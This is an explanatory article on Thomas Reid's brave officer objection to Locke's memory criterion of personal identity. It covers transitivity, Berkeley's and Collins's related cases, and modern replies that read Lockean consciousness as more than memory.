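# Reid's brave officer objection and the transitivity of personal identity

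## The boy, the officer and the general

The brave officer objection is an argument about personal identity that the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid published in 1785, in his *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man*. Reid aimed it at the English philosopher John Locke, who in 1694 had tied a person's identity over time to consciousness of the past. Reid took Locke to mean memory. On that reading, you are the person who did something long ago if and only if you can remember doing it. Reid argued that this leads to the contradiction that an old general both is and is not the boy he once was.

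Reid's objection belongs to the debate about the persistence of persons. When someone points to a child in an old class photograph and says "That's me", a theory of persistence has to explain what makes her that child and none of the others. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, which classes the memory theory as one of the psychological-continuity views. Most philosophers who have written on the question since the early twentieth century have accepted some view of this kind, and Reid attacked the simplest one.

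In Reid's story, a boy is flogged at school for robbing an orchard. As a young officer in his first campaign, he captures a standard (a military flag) from the enemy, and he still remembers the flogging. Late in life he becomes a general, and by then he remembers taking the standard but has "absolutely lost the consciousness of his flogging". Speaks (2006), in *Thomas Reid on personal identity*, quotes the sentence Reid used to introduce the case, which states that on Locke's doctrine a man "may be, and at the same time not be, the person" who did a particular act. Reid thought that Locke "probably did not see" this consequence. George Berkeley had published an earlier version of the case (Pomona College's *Intransitivity and criteria of personal identity*, 2010, gives the reference), but philosophers usually discuss Reid's.

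This telling uses "he" throughout, and so assumes that the story is about a single man. The term *person-stage* avoids that assumption. A person-stage is a person as he or she is at one time or during one short period. The boy, the officer and the general are three person-stages, and to say that the officer "is" the boy is to say that both are stages of one person. Some philosophers believe that people literally consist of such stages, as a football match consists of its two halves. Others dispute this, but Reid's argument does not depend on who is right.

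### Numerical identity

The word "same" covers two relations. Two fresh copies of today's newspaper are the same because they are exactly alike, which philosophers call *qualitative identity*, but they are still two copies. *Numerical identity* means being one and the same thing, so each thing is numerically identical only to itself.

Reid's argument concerns numerical identity. The general may be stouter and more honest than the boy who robbed the orchard, and his old schoolfellows may say that he is a different person now. They mean that he has become a different sort of person. In saying so, they assume that he is the boy they knew at school, which is the point Reid and Locke dispute.

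Numerical identity has three formal properties, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* treats as part of its definition:

- It is *reflexive*: everything is identical with itself. The woman who delivers your post is the woman who delivers your post. (Being taller is not reflexive, since nobody is taller than herself.)
- It is *symmetric*: if the woman who delivers your post is the coach of the local football team, then the coach is the woman who delivers your post. (Being a parent is not symmetric.)
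- It is *transitive*: if the woman who delivers your post is the coach, and the coach is the treasurer of the choir, then the woman who delivers your post is the treasurer.

Many familiar relations lack the third property, transitivity. House number 3 is next door to number 5, and number 5 is next door to number 7, but number 3 is not next door to number 7. Identity, however, must be transitive. If the coach is both the postwoman and the treasurer, there is only one woman, so the postwoman is the treasurer. Logicians can also prove transitivity from more basic principles, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relative Identity*.

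### Locke's claim and Reid's reading of it

Locke added his chapter on identity to the second edition of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694, after William Molyneux encouraged him to, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity*. He settled what a word stands for before asking what makes the thing the same over time. In Locke's *Of Identity and Diversity* (1694), a "man" is a living human animal, and he remains the same man as long as the same life continues in his body. A "person" is a thinking being that has reason and can consider itself as itself in different times and places.

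Locke thought that someone could be the same person as another without being the same man. In his example, the soul of a prince enters the body of a cobbler and brings with it the prince's consciousness of his past life. The result is the same person as the prince, accountable for the prince's actions, but everybody else would take him for the same man as the cobbler.

Locke placed personal identity in consciousness because consciousness is what allows a person to think of himself as a self at all. His central statement, in section 9 of the chapter (Book 2, chapter 27, cited as 2.27.9), is that "as far as this consciousness can be extended backwards" to a past action or thought, "so far reaches the identity of that person".

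Locke states both directions of the claim elsewhere. In section 16 he treats consciousness of a past event as enough for identity. If he had the same consciousness of seeing Noah's flood as of seeing the Thames overflow last winter, he could no more doubt that he was the self who saw the flood than that he was the self who saw the Thames. In section 24 he treats such consciousness as necessary, concluding that whatever he "cannot recollect" belongs to him no more than if some other being had thought or done it.

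Reid paraphrased Locke's doctrine before attacking it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity* prints the two versions side by side. Reid combined the statement from section 9 with a sentence from section 16, to the effect that whatever is conscious of present and past actions is the person to whom they belong. That summary is fair enough, but Reid made a larger change when he replaced the word "consciousness". He explained why in the essay available in Jonathan Bennett's modern English version, Reid's *Memory* (2006). He argued that consciousness is immediate knowledge of the present, and that only memory gives us immediate knowledge of what we did twenty years ago. Reid concluded that if Locke's claim about the past makes sense at all, it has to be a claim about memory.

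According to the *memory criterion*, a later person is the same person as an earlier one if and only if the later one can remember the earlier one's experiences or acts. A *direct memory link* connects two person-stages when the later one remembers something the earlier one experienced or did.

Only episodic memory, the recollection of an event at which one was present, makes a direct memory link. The general might read in an old punishment book that the school flogged him, and from then on remember *that* it happened, but this would be knowledge of a fact, like remembering that Napoleon lost at Waterloo.

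### The argument step by step

Reid's reasoning takes up a few sentences in the original. With every premise written out, it goes like this:

1. The officer can remember the boy's flogging.
2. If a later person can remember what an earlier person experienced or did, the later person is the earlier one.
3. So the officer is the boy (from 1 and 2).
4. The general can remember the officer's taking of the standard.
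5. So the general is the officer (from 2 and 4).
6. If the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, then the general is the boy.
7. So the general is the boy (from 3, 5 and 6).
8. The general cannot remember the boy's flogging.
9. If a later person cannot remember what an earlier person experienced or did, the later person is not the earlier one.
10. So the general is not the boy (from 8 and 9).

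Steps 7 and 10 contradict each other. Steps 1, 4 and 8 describe the case, step 6 is the transitivity of identity, and the rest come from the memory criterion. Reid treats remembering as sufficient for being the same person in step 2 and as necessary in step 9.

Reid's objection needs both halves of the "if and only if". A philosopher who accepted only step 2 would conclude that the general is the boy and has forgotten part of his own life, which is what most people would say anyway. One who accepted only step 9 would conclude that the general is not the boy. This is strange but not contradictory, because without step 2 there is no argument that the general is the officer or that the officer is the boy. Memory links the general to the officer and the officer to the boy, but not the general to the boy, so it cannot coincide with a transitive relation.

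Reid stipulates only that the general has forgotten the flogging. Suppose the general still remembers climbing the orchard wall that same morning. If the criterion requires only *some* memory of the boy's experiences, the general meets it, and step 10 no longer follows. There are two ways to restore the contradiction. One is to apply the criterion act by act, as Locke's wording in section 24 suggests, so that forgetting the flogging is enough to make the general a different person from the boy who was flogged. The other is to suppose a greater loss of memory. In the modern version in the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Personal Identity*, a young student pays a fine for overdue library books, and in middle age, as a lawyer, she remembers paying it. As an old woman she remembers her law career but has forgotten the fine and every other event of her youth. She then has no memory that connects her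 directly with the student, so the contradiction returns.

### Four claims that cannot all be true

The argument can therefore be put as a conflict between four claims:

1. Direct memory is sufficient for being the same person.
2. Direct memory is necessary for being the same person.
3. "Same person" is a transitive relation.
4. A case like the officer's is possible.

These four claims cannot all be true, although any three of them are consistent. The main responses to Reid differ over which to reject.

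Reid, like Berkeley before him, denied that identity consists in memory. He held that remembering an act proves that you did it, but that you could also have done it and forgotten. Other philosophers keep the memory criterion but no longer require the memory to be direct, so the general is the boy because a chain of memories connects them through the officer. A third response is to accept that "same person" is not transitive, even if "same thing" is. Denying the fourth claim would mean holding that nobody could ever forget in the pattern Reid describes, and there is little reason to think so.

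One can also reply on historical grounds that Locke never held the first two claims in this form. In a note to his edition of Reid, Bennett suggests that Locke may have meant only to give sufficient conditions and have taken the transitivity of identity for granted.

### What the general cannot recall

The fourth claim depends on how thoroughly the general has forgotten. Someone who isn't recalling an event may still be able to recall it, or may have lost the ability. You are probably not thinking about your last birthday, but you could if someone asked. Locke knew that this is normal, and he observes in section 10 that we never have all our past actions in view at once, and that even people with the best memories lose sight of one part while they look at another. If the memory criterion required actual recollection, people would stop being the person who ate their breakfast as soon as they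 turned their attention to their work. The criterion therefore has to say that a person can remember the past action, not that they are remembering it now.

The word "can" also makes Reid's case harder to construct. A general might not have thought of the flogging for forty years, yet remember it at once if he met the schoolmaster. He *can* remember it, so by the criterion he is the same person as the boy, step 8 is false, and no contradiction follows. Locke mentions in section 23 that minds often recover a memory after losing it for twenty years. Reid needs a general who could not recall the flogging whatever the prompting, and he stipulates one with the word "absolutely".

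A defender of the criterion could interpret "can" even more broadly, to include memories that only hypnosis or some future drug would restore. This would reduce the number of troublesome cases but not eliminate them, because a head wound might destroy whatever in the brain preserved the memory, leaving nothing to restore.

Locke did not deny that such losses occur. In section 20 he raises the objection himself: if I lose the memory of some parts of my life "beyond a possibility of retrieving them", am I not still the person who did those things? He answers that "I" here refers only to the man, and that one man may be different persons at different times. He adds that the law already applies this distinction, since it does not punish the sober man for what the madman did.

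So Locke had already accepted step 10. If the case had involved only the general and the boy, he could have replied that they are one man but two persons, and Reid could have objected that this was strange but not that it was contradictory. But the officer remembers the flogging, and the general remembers being the officer, so Locke's doctrine also implies that the general and the boy are the same person. Locke's distinction between man and person doesn't help here, because both of the incompatible verdicts are about the person.

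## Berkeley and Reid: identity does not consist in memory

Berkeley and Reid both took the contradiction to show that personal identity does not consist in memory. Berkeley published first, in 1732. By then a follower of Locke had accepted in print one of the stranger consequences of the memory criterion, that one man can be two persons.

### Collins's forty lost years

Anthony Collins (1676–1729) was a wealthy English free-thinker who befriended Locke in Locke's old age. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anthony Collins* describes his pamphlet war of 1707 and 1708 with Samuel Clarke, a philosopher in Newton's circle. The dispute began with a book by Henry Dodwell, who claimed that the soul would perish at death unless God intervened. Clarke replied that matter is always divisible, so consciousness cannot belong to anything material and must belong to an indivisible soul. Collins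 thought that a system of matter could be conscious even if none of its particles were, just as a rose has a scent that its individual particles lack.

Clarke and Collins also disagreed about identity. Clarke held that a thing remains the same only if its substance does. An oak exchanges its matter as it grows, so Clarke called its identity over time fictional. He thought a person really does remain the same, because the same soul continues. Collins followed Locke in placing personal identity in consciousness, and he invented a case to show that having the same soul is not enough.

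Gordon-Roth (2019), in *Tracing Reid's 'Brave Officer' Objection Back to Berkeley—And Beyond*, quotes the case from Collins's last contribution to the exchange. A man lives as a good Christian for forty years. Then an illness wipes out every idea in his soul, and he recovers with no memory of those years. He acquires ideas again as a young child does, and leads a debauched life until he dies. On Clarke's theory, he has the same soul throughout. Collins asked Clarke whether there had been one person or two.

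If Clarke said two, he would give up the claim that the same soul makes the same person. He would also have to explain how God could eternally reward one and punish the other when they share one soul. If Clarke said one, Collins wanted to know whether this being deserved reward or punishment, and what it would be conscious of while receiving it.

Collins himself answered that there had been two persons, "as much two persons as any two men in the world". He was not embarrassed by this, and he had a precedent in Locke, who had imagined a body with one consciousness by day and another by night and asked whether the day-man and the night-man would not be "two as distinct Persons, as Socrates and Plato".

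### Berkeley's reply in *Alciphron*

Berkeley wrote *Alciphron, or the Minute Philosopher*, a set of dialogues against free-thinkers, in Newport, Rhode Island, between 1729 and 1731. Alciphron speaks for the free-thinkers, whom Berkeley calls "minute philosophers", and Euphranor usually speaks for Berkeley. Personal identity comes up in section 8 of the seventh dialogue, during a discussion of the Trinity. Alciphron thinks that nobody can believe in such a mystery. Euphranor answers that Christians would seldom be asked for a clear idea of the persons of the Trinity if the only people who asked were those who could explain human personal identity. Alciphron sees "no such mystery in personal identity", because he takes it to consist in consciousness.

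Euphranor first supposes that "some violent accident or distemper" makes someone suddenly forget his whole past life, and asks whether this is still the same person. Alciphron replies that he is "the same man, but not the same person". He then accepts that a person can lose some old ideas, gain some new ones and remain the same person, but that "a total change is inconsistent with identity of person".

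Next comes a slow loss. Euphranor divides a stretch of someone's conscious life into three equal periods, and calls the ends of these periods A, B and C. By A, the person has acquired a certain number of ideas. By B, he has lost half of them and acquired as many new ones. By C, he has lost the remainder of the original ideas and replaced them with newer ones, while keeping those he acquired in the second period. Berkeley gives only the proportions, but with 100 ideas at each point the case looks like this:

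| | Ideas from the first period | Ideas from the second period | Ideas from the third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 50 | 50 |

A and B have 50 ideas in common, and so do B and C. A and C have none.

Euphranor argues that the persons in A and B are the same because they are conscious of common ideas, and that the same holds for the persons in B and C. He then cites a Latin axiom that things which agree with the same third thing agree with each other. For a symmetric relation such as identity, this amounts to transitivity. Since A and C are both the same person as B, they are the same person as each other. But C has no idea in common with A, so by Alciphron's second principle they are different persons. Berkeley has Euphranor conclude that "personal identity doth not consist in consciousness".

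Berkeley's case is tighter than Reid's in one respect, because it removes all of the person's original ideas, whereas Reid's leaves open whether the general remembers something else from his boyhood. But "idea" is a loose word. Two pupils who have learned the same geometry have ideas in common, and nobody would call them one person. Euphranor therefore needs the ideas in B to be ones that the person has kept from his own earlier experience, that is, memories.

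### Sudden loss and gradual loss

Collins's case does not produce a contradiction, because his illness is an obvious place to divide one person from another. If we ignore ordinary forgetting, the man shares memories with himself throughout the time before the illness, but shares none with the man after it. Someone who holds that personal identity consists in consciousness can therefore consistently say that one person ended with the illness and another began, even if this is hard to believe.

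In Berkeley's case, Alciphron has no such place to divide one person from another. If he divides A from B, he separates two person-stages that share half their ideas, although he thinks shared ideas make them the same person. Dividing B from C raises the same problem. If he makes no division, he has to count A and C as one person despite the total change between them. For the sudden loss, he needed only the principle that a total change ends a person. The gradual loss also brings in the principle that a partial change does not, and the two principles conflict over whether A and C are the same person.

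Alciphron could reply that two stages of one person must share at least nine-tenths of their ideas, not just half. Euphranor would then need more stages. If the person replaces a tenth of the original ideas in each period, neighbouring stages share nine-tenths of their ideas, but none of the original ideas is left after ten periods. A requirement of 99 per cent would take a hundred periods. In general, if the required proportion is *p*, the original ideas can all be replaced in about 1/(1 − *p*) periods.

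Alciphron can block this move only by requiring that a person keep every idea, so that *p* is 1. But then a person would cease to exist on forgetting a single idea, and Alciphron has already granted that people survive such losses. The contradiction follows even if Alciphron makes his threshold exact, so it doesn't come from vagueness about how much change is too much.

Euphranor offers no theory to replace the one he has attacked. Berkeley only needed to show that human persons are as hard to explain as divine ones. Alciphron complains that "you will never assist my faith, by puzzling my knowledge", and the conversation moves on to the kind of faith that shows itself in conduct.

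### The dispute over sources

Gordon-Roth collects historians' answers to the questions of who first raised this objection and where Reid found it. Raymond Martin and John Barresi trace it to Henry Grove in 1720, twelve years before *Alciphron*. Udo Thiel finds a similar objection in the early notes on "The Mind" by the American theologian Jonathan Edwards. Neither Grove nor Edwards necessarily influenced Reid. M. A. Stewart argues that Reid's likely source was George Campbell, writing in 1748, rather than Berkeley. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid* (2000) lists Campbell with Reid in the "common sense" school of philosophy, which makes borrowing plausible but doesn't prove it.

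These scholars think Berkeley's target was Locke. Gordon-Roth thinks it was Collins, and that Berkeley wrote the passage in reply to the case of the forty lost years.

Part of Gordon-Roth's evidence is that Collins and Euphranor both use the word "distemper" for the cause of the memory loss, while she reports that it appears nowhere in Locke's *Essay*. This is weak evidence by itself, because "distemper" was an ordinary word for an illness at the time. Gordon-Roth notes in a footnote that Locke wrote elsewhere in the *Essay* of disease stripping the mind of its ideas, and of a fever or a fall taking away reason or memory, but she discounts these passages because they don't concern the persistence of persons. Still, a fever or a fall matches Euphranor's "violent accident or distemper" better than Collins's case does, since Collins mentions only an illness.

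The resemblance between the two stories is stronger evidence. In section 20 of his chapter, Locke imagines losing the memory of "some parts" of his life. Collins and Euphranor instead imagine a bodily mishap that destroys all of a man's memories, and each asks an opponent whether the same person remains. If Berkeley had Collins's case in mind, his argument makes good sense as an answer to it. He starts from the sudden loss that Collins readily accepted, then makes the loss gradual and derives a contradiction.

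But Alciphron replies that the victim is the same man and not the same person, which is Locke's distinction. Fraser, who edited the *Works*, cites Locke's chapter on identity here. A few pages later, he says that Collins probably prompted Berkeley's discussion of free will.

Berkeley had several opportunities to learn what Collins thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he apparently met Collins at a gathering of free-thinkers in 1713. Gordon-Roth adds that Berkeley cited one of Collins's books the year after *Alciphron* appeared, and that he had been eager to learn Clarke's opinion of his own *Principles*. According to *Can Matter Think?*, a study of the Clarke–Collins correspondence, the exchange was widely read throughout the century. Berkeley therefore likely knew the case, but this evidence does not make it likely that he was thinking of Collins instead of Locke,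 whose *Essay* he also knew well.

Gordon-Roth's remaining argument is that it is more charitable to read Berkeley as objecting to Collins, because she thinks the objection succeeds against Collins and fails against Locke. On her reading, Collins used "consciousness" for single acts of thinking, which perish as soon as they occur, and relied on memory to connect them into one person, whereas Locke believed in a consciousness that itself lasts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, Collins agreed completely with Locke about the identity of persons. Even if the two did differ, Berkeley may not have noticed, since Reid read Locke and missed this feature of his view.

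Gordon-Roth admits that it is difficult, if not impossible, to discover what Berkeley intended, and that Berkeley may have assumed that an objection to Collins was also an objection to Locke. That assumption seems the most likely explanation. Collins may well have supplied the opening example, but nothing in the dialogue rules out Locke as a target.

Her research also matters to the philosophical question, because it shows that the memory criterion had at least one defender. Collins wrote that "personal identity consists only in having such a consciousness or memory". So even if Reid misread Locke, he was arguing against a view that someone held.

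### Reid's other objections to Locke

Reid tells the story of the officer in the sixth chapter of his essay on memory, the third of the *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man*. Just before the story, he mentions two other consequences of Locke's doctrine. If consciousness could pass from one thinking being to another, twenty thinking beings might be one person. And if a thinking being could lose all consciousness of its past actions, it might be several persons in succession. Reid held that both results contradict Locke's definition of a person as a thinking being.

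Locke knew about these consequences and accepted them, and Collins had defended the second one against Clarke. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Reid, Locke replied that he was asking what makes someone the same person, and that whether the same substance continues is a separate question. The officer's story is harder to answer in this way, because Locke's followers would have to accept a contradiction rather than an oddity.

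After the story, Reid insists that "consciousness" of the past can only mean memory, and he makes several further complaints. One is that Locke confused personal identity with our evidence for it. Remembering that I did something is how I know that I did it. For Reid, saying that remembering *makes* me the person who did it is like saying that a witness's testimony causes the event he describes.

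A defender of the memory criterion can fairly reply that the general's memory determines only how he is related to the young man who captured the standard. The defender need not claim that the memory produces the capture or changes anything about it. Later events often determine such relations. When a woman is elected mayor, it becomes true that her mother gave birth to a future mayor, although nothing about the birth has changed. Reid would have to show that identity cannot depend on later facts in this way.

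Reid also objected that consciousness never stays the same for two minutes. If identity consisted in consciousness, nobody would be the same person from one moment to the next, and nobody would be responsible for anything he had done. Consciousness also stops in deep sleep. Since Locke agreed that one thing cannot have two beginnings, Reid argued that on Locke's theory a person who slept soundly would permanently lose his identity.

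Reid's final objection is to the phrase "the same consciousness". Today's pain may be exactly like yesterday's, but it is a second pain. Similarly, Reid thought, today's consciousness can only be the same *kind* as yesterday's. If personal identity consisted only in this, we would be the same kind of person from day to day without being numerically the same person.

These last two objections assume that something lasting cannot consist of things that do not last. But a conversation can last an hour even though none of its sentences does. Reid would have answered that a conversation does not have identity in the strict sense, and this answer depends on his own account of identity.

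### Reid's own account of identity

Reid gives that account two chapters earlier, before he discusses Locke's theory of persons. Identity, he says, is a relation between something we know exists at one time and something we know existed at another. He does not offer this as a definition, because he thinks the notion is too simple to define. He thinks everyone understands what it means to ask whether two things are the same thing, and he can contrast identity with diversity and similarity, but he cannot explain it in other terms. He adds that identity requires uninterrupted existence. A thing that ceased to exist cannot be the same as a thing that began to exist later, because it would then have existed after it ended and before it began.

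Reid holds that a person has no parts and is what Leibniz called a "monad". He argues that a man who loses an arm is no less a person than before. If the arm had been part of the person, it would have had a claim to part of his estate and owed part of his debts, which is absurd. Reid also holds that the self is permanent, though its thoughts and feelings come and go.

Reid concludes that personal identity does not come in degrees. Nobody can be partly or nearly the same person as someone else. Our evidence of identity can come in degrees, so a court may be more or less sure that the claimant to an inheritance is the missing heir, but he either is the heir or he isn't.

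Reid held that physical objects, unlike persons, have only something which "for the conveniency of speech, we call identity" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A regiment keeps its name after all its original soldiers have died, and a warship keeps its name after shipwrights have replaced its masts and timbers. This view is close to that of Clarke, who had called the identity of an oak fictional.

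Memory is important in this account as evidence of identity. Reid says that he remembers a conversation with a Dr Stewart twenty years before, and that this memory is evidence both that the conversation took place and that he took part in it. He does not first recall the event and then work out who was there. By contrast, we identify other people and objects by how they look. A man who finds a stranger carrying his watch recognises it by its resemblance to the one he lost, and he could be mistaken.

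Reid therefore accepts half of the memory criterion in a sense. If the officer really remembers the flogging, it follows that he was the boy. But Reid denies that his being the boy *consists* in his remembering it. Similarly, if a woman is a widow, it follows that her husband has died, but his death does not consist in her being a widow. Reid rejects the other half of the criterion, that a person must remember a past event to be the one who was there. He knew who had given birth to him and nursed him, though he remembered neither the birth nor the nursing. So he can conclude that the general is the boy, even though the general has forgotten the flogging.

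This also gives a clear answer to Collins. If the same thinking being continues through the illness, the pious man and the debauched one are one person. Collins would then ask whether it is just to punish or reward this person for acts he cannot remember. Reid calls identity the foundation of all accountability, but he need not hold that identity alone justifies punishment. For example, one can believe that the general robbed the orchard and still think it pointless to flog him for it again.

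A more serious difficulty concerns the certainty that Reid ascribes to memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who seems to remember getting lost in a shopping mall as a child when this never happened. Such a person does not, strictly speaking, remember it. This preserves the rule that genuine memory guarantees identity, but we can still doubt whether a particular memory is genuine, because a false one may feel the same. Reid replies that a sane person cannot help believing what he distinctly remembers, and needs no further proof. This explains why we trust our memories, but does not show that they are always right.

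### From the contradiction to Reid's conclusion

Even if the officer's story refutes the memory criterion, we need several further premises to conclude that personal identity is simple and cannot be analysed. Reid did not rest that claim on the story. As *Reid on Memory and the Identity of Persons* (2006) explains, his method was to start from what seems obvious and certain, including the permanence of the self, and to keep it unless someone showed that it was unjustified.

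The contradiction concerns direct memory. Even if the general's identity with the boy does not depend on his remembering the boy's experiences, it might depend on memory in some more complicated way, for example through what the officer remembers. Berkeley and Reid both conclude from the failure of the simple theory that identity does not consist in consciousness or memory, but they need a separate argument against the more complicated theories.

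Other theories do not mention memory. The boy, the officer and the general are stages in the life of one human animal. Someone who believes that personal identity consists in the continuation of that life agrees with Reid that the general is the boy, and avoids the contradiction just as easily. But he also says what identity consists in, which Reid thinks impossible. The story gives no reason to prefer Reid's theory to this one.

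Reid's reason is that a living body changes its parts and a person has none. His argument about the severed arm does not establish that a person has no parts. A part of a thing need not have a share of its rights and obligations. A town council can own a hall although no councillor owns a share of it, and can be in debt although no councillor owes anything. Similarly, an arm could be part of a person without inheriting anything.

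Even if persons do lack parts, it does not follow that their identity is unanalysable. A particle with no parts might remain the same particle because it follows an unbroken path through space, and that would be an informative account of how a simple thing persists. Reid's own requirement of uninterrupted existence is not an analysis, because asking whether *this* thing has existed without interruption already involves asking whether it is the same thing.

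The fact that identity is all or nothing does not help either, because identity could still depend on something that has degrees. In many countries, for example, the law makes people adults on their eighteenth birthday and recognises no half-adults, although age increases continuously. Berkeley's example shows that identity cannot depend in this way on the proportion of ideas that two stages have in common, but it leaves open whether it could depend on something else.

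Reid's remaining claim is that identity is indefinable. Joseph Butler had already said this in a 1736 essay, with which Reid said he agreed completely. Butler compared personal identity with similarity and equality, and wrote that "all attempts to define would but perplex it". But we can often say when a relation holds without defining it. Even if equality is indefinable, we can find out whether there are as many cups as saucers by putting one cup on each saucer. A philosopher could likewise grant that identity is indefinable and still hold that a person at one time is the same as a person at another only if certain other facts connect them.

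J. A. Brook argued in a 1975 article, quoted in one of the Gifford Lectures, that there must always be such facts. He held that wherever there is identity, something must be "non-trivially sufficient" for it, meaning that some condition other than the identity itself guarantees it. Reid has to reject this principle. He was the infant his mother nursed but did not remember being nursed, so memory could not be the condition in every case, and he did not think anything else could be.

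The best defence of Reid is that explanations of identity have to stop somewhere. If someone says the general is the boy because he has the same brain, Reid can ask what makes it the same brain. If at some point the only answer is that it just is the same thing, he can ask why we should not have said that about the person in the first place. His opponent may reply that the identity of a brain consists in the gradual replacement of its parts, which is how Reid himself treats regiments and ships. The officer's story can't be used to settle this dispute, because both sides agree that the general is the boy.

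## The reply that Locke did not mean memory

Some of Locke's modern defenders think Reid was wrong to replace "consciousness" with "memory", and that correcting this mistake removes the contradiction. On their reading, a person remains the same because a single consciousness continues throughout his life. He learns about its earlier stages by remembering them, but remembering them does not make them his. The boy, the officer and the general have one consciousness, so they are one person, regardless of what the general has forgotten.

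In *A objeção de Thomas Reid à teoria lockiana da identidade pessoal*, Freitas (2020) answers Reid by distinguishing the "ontological" continuity of a consciousness, which is its continued existence, from psychological continuity, which depends on what a person can recall. Having the same consciousness is transitive, just as having the same mother is. If the general has the officer's consciousness and the officer has the boy's, the general has the boy's.

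### A consciousness and a life

Margaret Atherton, a historian of philosophy, developed this reading in a 1983 article by comparing a consciousness with the life of an animal. Locke had already explained that an oak remains the same oak while its matter changes, as long as one life continues in it through parts organised to take in and distribute nourishment. In section 10 of *Of Identity and Diversity* he himself says that one consciousness can unite different substances into one person, as one life unites different bodies into one animal. Atherton concluded, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that nobody else can have my consciousness "any more than any organism can have my life".

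Gordon-Roth adds that a consciousness is not identical with the thoughts it contains, just as a life is not identical with particular breaths. A dog's life continues after each breath ends, and she thinks a person's consciousness can likewise continue after he forgets an experience.

Atherton also argued that Locke could not have meant memory. We are often conscious without remembering anything. Locke also wrote at length about forgetting and did not believe in total recall, so he would have seen that a theory based on memory leaves gaps. But he might have seen the gaps and accepted them, as Collins did when he counted two persons in one man.

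In *The Metaphysical Fact of Consciousness in Locke's Theory of Personal Identity* (2012), Weinberg distinguishes two senses of "consciousness", and she kept the distinction in her 2016 book on Locke. The first is the awareness of oneself as perceiving, which accompanies every perception and lasts only as long as the perception does. The second is the ongoing self of which one is aware at such moments. Weinberg calls the existence of this self an objective fact, meaning that it holds even if only God can know it.

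Weinberg's main evidence comes from section 25, where Locke says that the self has existed "in a continued duration more than one instant" and refers to "the same continued consciousness". Elsewhere in the *Essay*, Locke uses "duration" for the continued existence of things between one of our ideas and the next. Weinberg infers that a consciousness also exists through gaps in our awareness, such as dreamless sleep.

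If she is right, Locke has an answer to Reid's complaint that today's consciousness can only be of the same kind as yesterday's. Locke agreed that a thought perishes as soon as it begins, and he said in section 13 that "the same consciousness" is not the same individual act. Reid's complaint would then apply to momentary awareness but not to the ongoing self.

Weinberg also argues from Locke's belief in a last judgment, at which God will punish and reward persons for what they did. By then people will have forgotten much of what they did. God can restore their memories, but he must first know which memories belong to whom, and he cannot learn this from what each person happens to recall. In section 13 Locke worries that someone might be conscious of doing what another being did, and he trusts in God's goodness to prevent such a "fatal error" where reward and punishment are at stake. This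 would not be an error if seeming to remember an act were enough to make someone its author.

This is good evidence that Locke meant more than memory. But in the same section he describes consciousness of a past action as "a present representation of a past action", which would also define memory. Collins used the same phrase to explain what he meant by "consciousness or memory". Weinberg accepts that Locke uses "consciousness" in both senses, and the dispute is over which sense he means when he says what makes someone the same person.

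### What forgetting proves

Gordon-Roth applies this reading to the transitivity objection. I can remember an experience only if my consciousness includes it, so remembering an act proves that I have the same consciousness as the person who did it. Because human memory is imperfect, forgetting an act doesn't prove that I have a different consciousness, just as lacking a receipt for a coat doesn't prove that I stole it.

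The officer's memory of the flogging therefore proves that he has the boy's consciousness, and the general's memory of taking the standard proves that he has the officer's. So the general has the boy's consciousness, even though he has forgotten the flogging. Gordon-Roth accepts that memory is sufficient for being the same person but denies that it is necessary, so the contradiction she finds in Collins does not arise for Locke.

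Her position is close to Reid's. He too thought that memory is evidence of identity, and that the general is the same person as the boy. But Reid took memory as evidence that an indivisible thinking being has continued to exist, whereas Locke's defenders take it as evidence of the continuation of a consciousness, which for all we know could pass from one thinking substance to another.

Locke's account of memory in an earlier chapter of the *Essay* gives this reply some support. He describes memory as a power to revive past perceptions and to be aware of having had them before. Weinberg points out that Locke lists two defects of this power, losing an idea completely and reviving it too slowly to be useful. Both are failures to revive ideas. The general's forgetting would then be a fault in his memory, and his consciousness could still be intact.

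In section 10, though, Locke writes of "consciousness being interrupted always by forgetfulness", which is hard to reconcile with a consciousness that forgetting leaves intact. Defenders of the reply can say that only momentary awareness stops, and that Locke thinks these interruptions raise doubts about whether the same substance continues, which "concerns not personal identity at all". But a few lines later he says that a being is the same self *as far as* it can repeat the idea of a past action with the consciousness it had at first. Reid could fairly ask why Locke set this limit if he thought the self extended beyond it.

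### Nestor and Socrates

In section 14 Locke imagines a man whose soul was once in Nestor or Thersites, Greeks at the siege of Troy. The man is conscious of nothing that either of them did. Locke concludes that he is no more the same person as either of them than if his soul had begun to exist with his present body. Here the lack of memory seems enough to make him a different person.

Gordon-Roth points out that Locke ends the section by saying that if the man once finds himself conscious of "any of the actions of Nestor", he finds himself the same person as Nestor, so a single action is enough. Locke also mentions meeting someone who believed he had the soul of Socrates. Gordon-Roth argues that if such a man remembered drinking the hemlock, he would be the Socrates who had earlier questioned Glaucon in Plato's *Republic*, even if he remembered nothing of that conversation. The general is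 related to the boy in the same way, because he remembers being the officer, and the officer was the boy.

This explains why the general is the boy, but Reid had derived that conclusion too. To remove the contradiction, Gordon-Roth also has to show that Locke would not infer from a lack of memory that two persons are different, and Locke seems to make that inference earlier in the same section. If forgetting never disproves identity, the man might have Nestor's consciousness and have forgotten Troy entirely. Weinberg replies that Locke is describing the matter from the man's own point of view. That reading fits Locke's question whether the man can "conceive himself" the same person as Nestor, but not his conclusion that the man *is* "no more one self" with Nestor.

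### Memories lost beyond retrieval

In section 20, Locke considers an objector who has permanently forgotten part of his life, and replies that "I" here refers only to the man. This seems to commit Locke to saying that the general is not the person who robbed the orchard.

Gordon-Roth thinks Locke's account does not make the general and the boy different persons. Locke says that one man would be different persons at different times if he could have "distinct incommunicable consciousness" at those times. On her reading, the general and the boy do not meet this condition, because the officer's memories show that they share a consciousness. She infers that someone can lose a memory beyond all possibility of retrieval only if his consciousness is distinct from that of the person who had the experience.

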